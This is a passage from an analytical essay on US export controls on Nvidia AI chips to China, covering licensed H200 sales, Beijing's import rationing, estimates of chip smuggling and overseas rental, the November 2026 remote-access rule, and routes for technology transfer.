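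The Hong Kong figure is the hardest to fit with the others. It comes from two unnamed people whom Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. If both accounts are right, nearly all the chips in the stockpile arrived in under four months. Nvidia's revenue for roughly the same period accounts for at most 100,000 chips, so the company probably hadn't yet sold most of the stockpile to Chinese customers.

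A *Financial Times* report from August supports this reading. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the newspaper reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them made for Chinese customers. The stockpile is probably real, but chips held by Nvidia don't count toward China's installed compute.

If Beijing did admit the chips, they would add greatly to China's computing power. The combined processing speed of 600,000 H200s is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, and more than twice that of the Colossus supercomputer in mid-2025. The chips alone would draw about 420 megawatts.

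The buyers' names drew the most attention in the disclosure. BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 150,000 for Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire called it astonishing that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. His share is correct, but the records cover approvals, and only a small part of the chips had arrived. Inquisitr adds that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on the list also doesn't settle whether a company would put the chips to military use.

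The records also weaken the software argument for selling. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were from AMD, in four lots of 75,000 for companies belonging to ByteDance and Tencent and for DiDi and Kuaishou. AMD's chips run its own software, ROCm, instead of Nvidia's CUDA, so at least a third of the approved chips would not have made Chinese developers more dependent on Nvidia. They might have reduced that dependence, because a company that uses both brands has to write software that isn't specific to either.

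### How Beijing rationed the chips

Beijing changed its position on H200 purchases several times in 2026. Early in the year it authorised 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies had not placed firm orders. In May, Reuters reported that none had been delivered. In July, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited quantities. It put the likely total at fewer than 200,000, less than half the number authorised earlier.

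Under the July offer, the companies were also instructed to use the H200s for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference. This division makes sense if the aim is to import as little as possible, because Chinese chips are hardest to substitute for foreign ones in training, while Huawei and its Chinese competitors can already compete in inference. Inference is probably the larger market in the long run. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still working towards self-sufficiency.

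Each purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. By August the commission had let ByteDance and Tencent bring in roughly 10,000 H200s each. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips. Some chips may therefore be in Hong Kong because Beijing wanted them there, not because they are waiting to cross the border.

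Rationing costs Chinese companies a lot. At the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, at least twice what Nvidia probably charges. One asking price is weak evidence, but it suggests that buyers can't easily use Huawei's chips instead, which was Hirschman's test for dependence. So Chinese companies do depend on Nvidia, as the supporters of selling say. But Beijing sets China's import policy, and it has been willing to let the companies go short of chips. A threat from Washington to stop shipments has little force because Beijing is already stopping most of them.

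Beijing let in some H200s when Chinese labs' training suffered, so it does care about losing access to them. Washington may therefore have some leverage when those labs are struggling, but over thousands of chips rather than millions.

### The rush for a weaker chip

A better sign of demand came in October, when Reuters reported orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500. This chip is made for powerful office computers and is weak enough to sell to China without the restrictions on the best data-centre chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders were more than 6 million, worth nearly $70 billion.

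The companies plan to use these chips mainly for inference, which Beijing wants them to run on Chinese chips. They may find CUDA hard to give up, which would keep them dependent on Nvidia. But Huawei couldn't fill its own orders at the time, so the companies may have wanted any decent chip they could get, which wouldn't make them dependent on Nvidia for long.

The orders probably also overstate demand. Nvidia told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, according to one of Reuters' sources. A buyer who expects to get a tenth of its order has reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Another source said Nvidia can make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. One large buyer projected that deliveries would reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). Those deliveries would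 bring in about $8 billion over more than a year.

Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia blamed "outdated" American restrictions. Two weeks later, a spokesperson also criticised China's import limits.

### The argument inside China

China's official press has argued over the H200 much as Americans have, though with the aims reversed. In favour of buying, commentators point out that Chinese companies have the engineers and the customers but not enough good chips. Without more of them, companies train their models more slowly and can serve fewer users. Wang and Delach cite a July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which said that the Nvidia chip then open to Chinese buyers could not meet the needs of training models with a trillion weights. (They call the chip the H200, but it must have been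 the H20.)

The case for refusing the chips has more support in the official press. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening couldn't restore trust, because Chinese firms would still worry that Washington might interrupt their supply. Other writers say that foreign chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they need large orders and practical experience, which is the outcome ITIF hopes for.

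Security is another objection. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which could let outsiders spy on a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any, and Beijing offered no public proof. The accusation also suited Beijing's aim of getting companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, it's hard to expect any country to run its critical systems on a rival's chips while the rival's officials talk about the leverage this gives them.

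*People's Daily* has also warned that Nvidia locks in customers through CUDA, and has called for Chinese software tools to replace it. So Lutnick and the Party newspaper agree on how the lock-in works. His public remark about addiction can only have helped the Chinese officials who wanted to refuse the chips.

Wang and Delach covered official newspapers and commentators close to policy, which tend to defend the government's line. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance rarely contradict that line in public, but their orders show that they want the chips. Beijing's policy in the second half of 2026 was a compromise that favored the government's line. Companies got enough H200s to relieve their worst shortages but too few to build their businesses on.

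### What the sales were worth to Nvidia

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2%. The company had forecast $108 billion, give or take 2%, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. It would have beaten the top of that range without the Chinese sales.

Profit matters more for research than revenue does. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 75%. At that rate, the Hopper sales earned $1.8 billion in gross profit, or $1.2 billion if Nvidia bore all of Washington's 25% charge. In the same quarter, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. With that much cash to spare, it doesn't need Chinese customers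 to pay for its next chip. The claim that Chinese sales fund American research is therefore weak for now, though this could change if the AI boom ended.

The revenue argument may be stronger for other companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by more than the market would explain, reducing their combined value by about $130 billion. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

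This is good evidence that export controls can do real damage to the companies that must obey them. But it describes a typical supplier, mostly before the AI boom. Such a supplier has to look for new customers when it loses old ones, while Nvidia already has more customers than it can serve.

Colette Kress warned in November 2025 that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's revenue doubled over the next year with very little access to China. She may have been thinking less of revenue than of China's many AI developers, who find faults in Nvidia's products and write software for them. Their work does benefit Nvidia, and the software often helps it in every market, but the benefit is hard to measure. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Kress later halted the Hopper shipments as interim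 chief executive, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day.

### Whether chips for China use up scarce supply

When a company can sell everything it makes, a sale to China brings in little extra revenue, because another customer would have bought the same factory capacity. China gets few RTX PRO 5500s, for example, because Nvidia can earn more from other chips. Radar Digital reports that Nvidia prioritizes its most advanced and profitable processors and that TSMC is directing capacity to products such as Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

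The January 2026 rule tried to protect American buyers. Applicants had to show that their exports wouldn't reduce the supply available to US customers, and they could sell no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers. Officials would find the first condition hard to check, because even an American company that no longer wants H200s might well have wanted the Blackwells that TSMC could have made instead of H200s for China.

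A B300 has two dies, each about as large as the H200's single die, so the silicon in 600,000 H200s could have made about 300,000 B300s. That is roughly 5% of Nvidia's output for 2026 by processing speed. This rough estimate is an upper limit on the loss, since memory or packaging might have run out first, and Nvidia may have made some of the H200s from dies it already had. Even so, it is a lot of output to give up for chips that are sitting in a warehouse. If Nvidia still owns the H200s, it could recover most of the loss by selling them outside China.

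### What small sales say about an open market

Supporters of selling reasonably reply that Nvidia's Chinese sales are small because two governments have restricted them, so they are a poor guide to what an open market would be worth. In April 2026, Huang told Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

An open market would be much bigger. Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, five times the licensed sales. If China again accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue, its share before the 2022 controls, and sales elsewhere didn't change, sales to China would be about $40 billion a quarter. Nvidia couldn't supply that many more chips soon, but it could probably persuade TSMC to expand if it expected the orders to last.

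But Washington can't create this market by issuing licences. It has tried twice. After it licensed the H20 in August 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Nvidia blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. The H200 sold far better a year later, but only in the months when Beijing let some in. Beijing might admit more if Washington made a long-term promise of steady supply, but no administration can bind the next one, and this one reversed its own policy on the H20 within months.

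Nvidia also cannot earn $50 billion a year in China without adding greatly to Chinese compute. At $25,000 to $50,000 each, that would buy 1 to 2 million H200s. Even 1 million would exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output in total processing speed.

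## How smuggling and overseas rental affect a ban

While about 600,000 licensed H200s waited in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were getting American chips in two other ways. They bought smuggled ones, including Blackwells that Washington won't license for China at all, and they rented chips in foreign data centres, which was legal until November 2026. Smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

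Some people conclude from smuggling and overseas rental that a ban is futile and that the United States might as well sell the chips and take the money. Others say that these leaks are expensive and limited, so a ban still achieves most of its purpose. Which view is right depends on how many chips get through, what they cost and who ends up using them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The estimates here are in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's. An H200 counts as one and a B300 as about 2.5. (By TPP, which gives credit for 4-bit calculation, a B300 counts as 3.8.)

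The best-known early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It ran a simulation many times with different guesses about the number of smuggling operations and how many chips each one moved. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

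Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated total smuggling to China from both the exporting and receiving ends. On the export side, allegations in indictments and news investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch guessed that 25% of smuggling becomes public, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate from this side is about 530,000. This is lower than the 1.1 million obtained by dividing 282,000 by 25%, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

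On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each probably sells in a year, and got about 700,000. Combining this with the estimate from the other side gave 660,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely heavily on guesses. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of the chips allegedly smuggled.

The highest figure is 1.5 gigawatts, from Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They have long counted more chips leaving Asian factories than they can find in data centres outside China, and they cite trade statistics as further evidence. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Part of this gap arises because China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. The prices are harder to explain innocently. Servers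 that China imported through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server and far more than that of an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a similar mismatch for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

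An H100 might need 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts could power 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 Blackwells, which are equivalent to 1.9 million H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips, which implies only 1 kilowatt each.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range |
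|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | None | 1.1 to 1.9 million, converted from power |

The last two rows roughly agree once we adjust for their end dates, which are a year apart. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 in 2026. Adding Epoch's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, which is within the converted range. This check is rough because the trade figures include some ordinary servers and the declared values may include a smuggler's markup.

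If 620,000 is about right, smugglers brought in roughly 70% as much compute in 2026 as Huawei made, but only about 3% as much as the United States added.

None of these totals includes the biggest known leak, the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei. These were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, more than Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025. The leak came from TSMC's failure to check one customer, which turned out to be a front for Huawei, rather than from dozens of resellers smuggling finished Nvidia chips. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024. By April 2025 it was facing a possible fine of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites.

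### Megaspeed and the court cases

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, put them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000 of the chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

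Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. As Grunewald points out, Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found on the later visits, so outsiders can't tell whether the 50,000 were ever missing. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Grunewald relays a report by *The Information*, based on two people who know her, that she helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) connects her to a Chinese data centre that had Blackwells. Nobody has tested these claims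 in court.

Very few of the allegations have led to a completed case. In one that did, a company called Hao Global reached a plea deal over 1,776 H100s believed to have gone to China, which is under 1% of the total in Epoch's database. The biggest pending case concerns servers made by Supermicro, one of whose co-founders was charged in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, but they explicitly allege that the servers continued to China for only $510 million of that amount. They argue that the rest went there too because the intermediary had nowhere to put the machines. Grunewald adds that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while the country's data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total.

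Prosecutors may never keep up with smugglers. Selling banned chips isn't a crime inside China, so buyers and resellers there have little to fear. CNAS estimated that profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

Throughout 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive in November 2026. When he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he told its chairman, Tim Scott, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated"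 supply chain.

Huang was more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements could be true even if all 50,000 chips went to China. He also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is probably right but doesn't deny that smuggling took place.

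### What the prices show

If smuggling had made the controls irrelevant, banned chips would cost about the same in China as elsewhere. They nearly did around September 2024, when the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The smuggling deals in Epoch's database from around that time show markups of roughly 30% to 100%.

Prices have since risen sharply. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan at the start of 2026 and more than twice that by June, according to 何. The June price was about $1.1 million, compared with roughly $400,000 in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*对华禁售有钱也能买到*, 2026). By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). An eight-chip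 H200 server cost over 6 million yuan in October, roughly triple its price a year earlier. Even servers with the A100, from the generation before Hopper, tripled in price, reaching $82,000 in June (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026).

This is good evidence that compute is scarce in China, but weaker evidence that the American ban caused the scarcity. James attributes the June jump partly to a customs freeze, and Beijing was keeping out licensed H200s at the same time. Demand also grew. Prices can rise even while smugglers bring in more chips than ever, and trade figures suggest this happened in 2026. The prices cited are also asking prices, and a company that orders thousands of chips may pay much less.

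The markup also makes smuggling more attractive. At the November prices, a smuggler could gross as much as $2.8 million on one server. Tougher enforcement raises the price, which gives smugglers more money to fund further attempts.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting chips overseas was much simpler than smuggling them, because the law allowed it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said that export rules didn't cover computing capacity provided over a network. BIS repeated the opinion in 2014, still years before anyone trained a large language model.

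The big Chinese companies made full use of overseas rental. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, for the use of 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip slightly older than the B300. A smuggled B300 cost about $70,000 at the time, not including a building, electricity or repairs, so the companies had little reason to take the legal risk of smuggling.

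*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates that China rents about 670,000 H100-equivalents. It starts with all the American AI chips sold since 2022, about 20 million H100-equivalents, and subtracts those nobody could have rented, such as chips that American frontier labs keep for themselves. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates about 1 million. Neither estimate comes from rental records, which the US government also lacks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

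Chinese companies would have had access to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025: 670,000 rented, 660,000 smuggled, and about 1.2 million from domestic production and legal imports. ChinaTalk's own total is 2.7 million. Rented and smuggled chips make up just over half of the 2.5 million, slightly more than Grunewald's "almost half". By either estimate, smuggling and rental roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies.

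By August 2026 BIS was mapping the overseas rental trade, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). Chinese companies expected tighter limits, and Reuters reported on 12 November that they were rushing to reserve capacity abroad (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

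### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November doesn't ban renting directly. It controls the chips that go into the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The threshold is low:

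12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

Only 200 B300s are needed to reach the same total, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s far exceed it. A start-up can still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but it needs a BIS licence to rent enough to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster explains that splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit if the data centres are linked to share the load.

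Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Many of their Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is. American-owned data centres there are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sales. According to Al Jazeera's *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), BIS said these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion" and called the requirement a "logical extension" of earlier ones. A third part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories to accept designs from unapproved customers, a route Huawei used to get dies from TSMC.

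The effects came quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders, some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is ten times the value of the Tencent deal. But many customers may only be waiting for licences, so it's too early to count all of this as compute that China has lost.

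Lawyers and former officials have objected to how Washington made the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a CFR fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Commerce Department also put the rule into force before taking public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal "contestable", and data centre operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to be annoyed by them.

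The rules also have practical gaps. Sellers need a licence only if they know who will use the chips, so the requirement depends on sellers checking carefully. For existing services, the stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to operators who want more American chips, though most do. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States, which a licence requirement for Malaysia does not address.

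Another objection is that renting was the safer way to supply China, because the operator can cut a customer off. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for renting over selling in a CNAS piece. Their argument is strong against selling H200s outright, but weaker as a defence of the rentals before November, because Washington didn't know who the customers were and had no legal power to stop most of them.

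### Is a leaky ban futile?

Quartz wrote that a thriving black market had made the debate over chip exports "largely academic", and estimates for 2026 partly support this. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China by early November, while smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of 620,000 H100s. By these estimates, the licensed trade that Washington and Beijing spent a year arguing about was less than a tenth the size of the illegal one.

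A ban would be futile if it let through about as much compute as China would have bought without it. In Khan and colleagues' cautious scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's production for 2026 is about 15 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits, so China's share would be about 4 million. The 620,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are around 15% of that. Adding every rented chip, including those that companies had been renting for years, brings the total to between 1.3 and 1.6 million, which is under half. Beijing might not have let its companies buy 4 million, but the controls still seem to have kept out more compute than leaked through.

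Smuggled chips have become very expensive, but until November 2026 a Chinese company with enough money could legally rent the best chips in the world at roughly the market price. High prices for smuggled chips in Shenzhen were therefore a poor guide to what Tencent was paying to rent chips in Japan. This also qualifies the opposite inference, that the ban works because leaks are costly and limited.

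The limit also constrains the country as a whole more than its best labs. Scarce chips go to whoever will pay most, and in China that is usually the handful of companies training frontier models. CNAS identified 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwells in newer models, although such signs can't show whether a lab smuggled the chips or rented them. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to financing filings that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes.

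The leaky ban of 2022 to 2026 probably reduced ordinary AI use in China a lot, such as serving customers and running many experiments at once, but it did much less to stop a top lab from assembling one good training cluster. The November rule could change that if it holds, because renting was the cheapest way to get a big cluster and smugglers would struggle to replace the rented chips. A lab that loses 15,000 rented B200s would have to find nearly 1,900 eight-chip servers on the black market. At $3.4 million each, they would cost over $6 billion, five times what Tencent agreed to pay.

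### Do legal sales replace smuggling or hide it?

Phillips-Robins expects a limited number of legal chips to displace smuggled ones, and current prices support this. A B300 costs up to $425,000 on the black market, or $170,000 per H100-equivalent, while a licensed H200 probably costs $25,000 to $50,000. Hardly anyone would choose the smuggled chip if they could get enough legal ones, except perhaps a lab that relies on 4-bit calculation.

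The H20 provides the closest thing to a test of whether legal sales reduce smuggling. After Washington stopped its sale in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in about three months. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, black-market demand appeared to fall. The timing is consistent with such an effect, but Epoch isn't sure whether smuggling picked up again after Beijing blocked the H20. Some of the smuggling would also have happened anyway, because Blackwell servers were becoming widely available that spring and smugglers' customers most wanted the B200, which is no substitute for an H20.

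The H200 hasn't been a test at all, because so few got in.

Washington approved the sale of about 880,000 H200s. If Beijing had let them in and they had replaced every smuggled chip, one for one in computing power, the first 620,000 a year would have added nothing to Chinese compute. Even in this best case for selling, about 260,000 would have been extra. If they had replaced only half of the smuggled chips, about 570,000 would have been extra. Reduced smuggling can offset a small sale, but not one of millions of chips, because too few chips are smuggled.

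Legal sales can also give smugglers some cover. When every H200 in China was illegal, an inspector or journalist who found one had evidence of a crime. Now someone has to check whether the chip matches a licence. Smuggled Blackwells don't get this cover, because there are no legal B300s on the mainland.

Legal renting probably gave smugglers better cover than legal sales did. Grunewald finds that in most of the big cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any obvious use for. While Chinese firms could legally rent chips in Southeast Asia, such a company could say its order was for Chinese tenants. The November rule removes that excuse for any large order. Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that smugglers have already started looking to Europe, where exporters don't face the new country-wide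 licence requirement.

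## What technology China gains by buying, pressure or theft

Any Nvidia chip that reaches China, legally or not, adds compute and gives Chinese engineers something to learn from. Zongyuan Zoe Liu thinks China buys chips to learn how to do without them. If she is right, a sale harms the United States more than the added compute alone would, because Chinese engineers will still have what they learned when the chips wear out in a few years.

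China can learn from American chip companies by taking their products apart, using those products in large numbers, requiring the companies to share technology in return for access to its market, or stealing the technology. Each method gives China different knowledge, and theft doesn't require any sales.

### Taking a chip apart

Engineers reverse-engineer a chip by stripping off its packaging, grinding the silicon away layer by layer, photographing each layer under a microscope and tracing the circuits from the pictures. This used to be a practical way to enter the business. AMD's first microprocessor, in 1975, was a reverse-engineered copy of the Intel 8080, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. A year later, when Intel began putting microcode (built-in low-level instructions) in its processors, AMD licensed the microcode.

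Copying all the circuits in Nvidia's H200 would be an enormous job, because the chip has about 80 billion transistors, compared with a few thousand in Intel's 8080. Engineers can still learn a good deal from taking an H200 apart, such as how much of the silicon is devoted to arithmetic and how the processor connects to its memory, though Nvidia describes much of its chips' layout in its own technical papers. Analysts found foreign dies and memory in Huawei's AI chips the same way.

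The chip reveals much less about how to make it. It doesn't record the temperatures, gases and timings of the hundreds of steps in TSMC's factory, or the adjustments that raised the yield. TechNode (2019) makes this point about an AMD processor designed for GlobalFoundries' production process. It argues that even with a stolen design, a Chinese factory would probably have produced a larger chip full of bugs.

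An H200 copied for SMIC's factories would also have a low yield, because its die is about 814 square millimetres. At the defect rate that gives a 12.5% yield on Huawei's 665-square-millimetre dies, only about 8% of the copies would work. Huawei has been making its dies smaller, which raises yield, so even having Nvidia's complete design for a large die wouldn't help it much.

The number of chips sold hardly matters for reverse engineering, since a laboratory needs only a few to take apart. China has had Nvidia's Hopper chips for years, and smugglers have since brought in the newer Blackwells. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so licensing another 100,000 of them would give Chinese engineers almost nothing new to study.

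### Learning by running large clusters

The number of chips matters more for learning how to operate them. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 loses one about every 44 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 loses one about every 26 minutes. Because the chips in a training run have to stay synchronized, one failure can stop them all. Operators of the larger cluster have to learn how to save progress without slowing the run much, catch a faulty chip before it corrupts the results, and bring in a spare without starting again. They can't get much practice at this on a small cluster.

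Some of this knowledge is useful on any chip, including how to divide a model among thousands of processors and how to cool the building, while skills such as writing CUDA kernels apply only to Nvidia's chips. Huawei cannot learn from any of it how to design a better processor, nor can SMIC learn how to make one.

There is little hard evidence on how much Chinese companies have learned this way. The closest evidence is Google and Anthropic's move away from Nvidia. Because of that move, Just Security calls Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug". A Chinese lab that wants to do the same has to find enough Chinese chips.

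Chinese labs can also get this experience without buying chips. Until November 2026 they could learn to train on large clusters by renting them in Malaysia or Japan, although the data centre's owner got most of the practice in running the machines. They can still learn on Huawei's clusters, which helps Huawei too. So learning is partly an argument for selling, because a Chinese engineer who spends the year fixing problems on H200s isn't spending it on Ascends.

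### Technology as the price of entry

The US Trade Representative set out the official American case on coerced technology transfer in March 2018, in the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows Washington to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. The Trade Representative found that China used joint-venture requirements, limits on foreign ownership, and administrative reviews and licensing to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology. The findings also included objections to China's rules on technology licensing, state-backed purchases of American companies and break-ins into American computer networks. The last two are serious complaints, but they aren't conditions that companies must meet to sell in China.

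Beijing replied that September in a white paper, part of which appeared as China Daily's *The facts and China's position on China-US trade friction* (2018). It said that foreign companies had signed contracts voluntarily and that the government had never had a policy of forcing them to transfer technology. It argued that multinationals pass on ageing technology so they can keep earning from it while they develop something newer.

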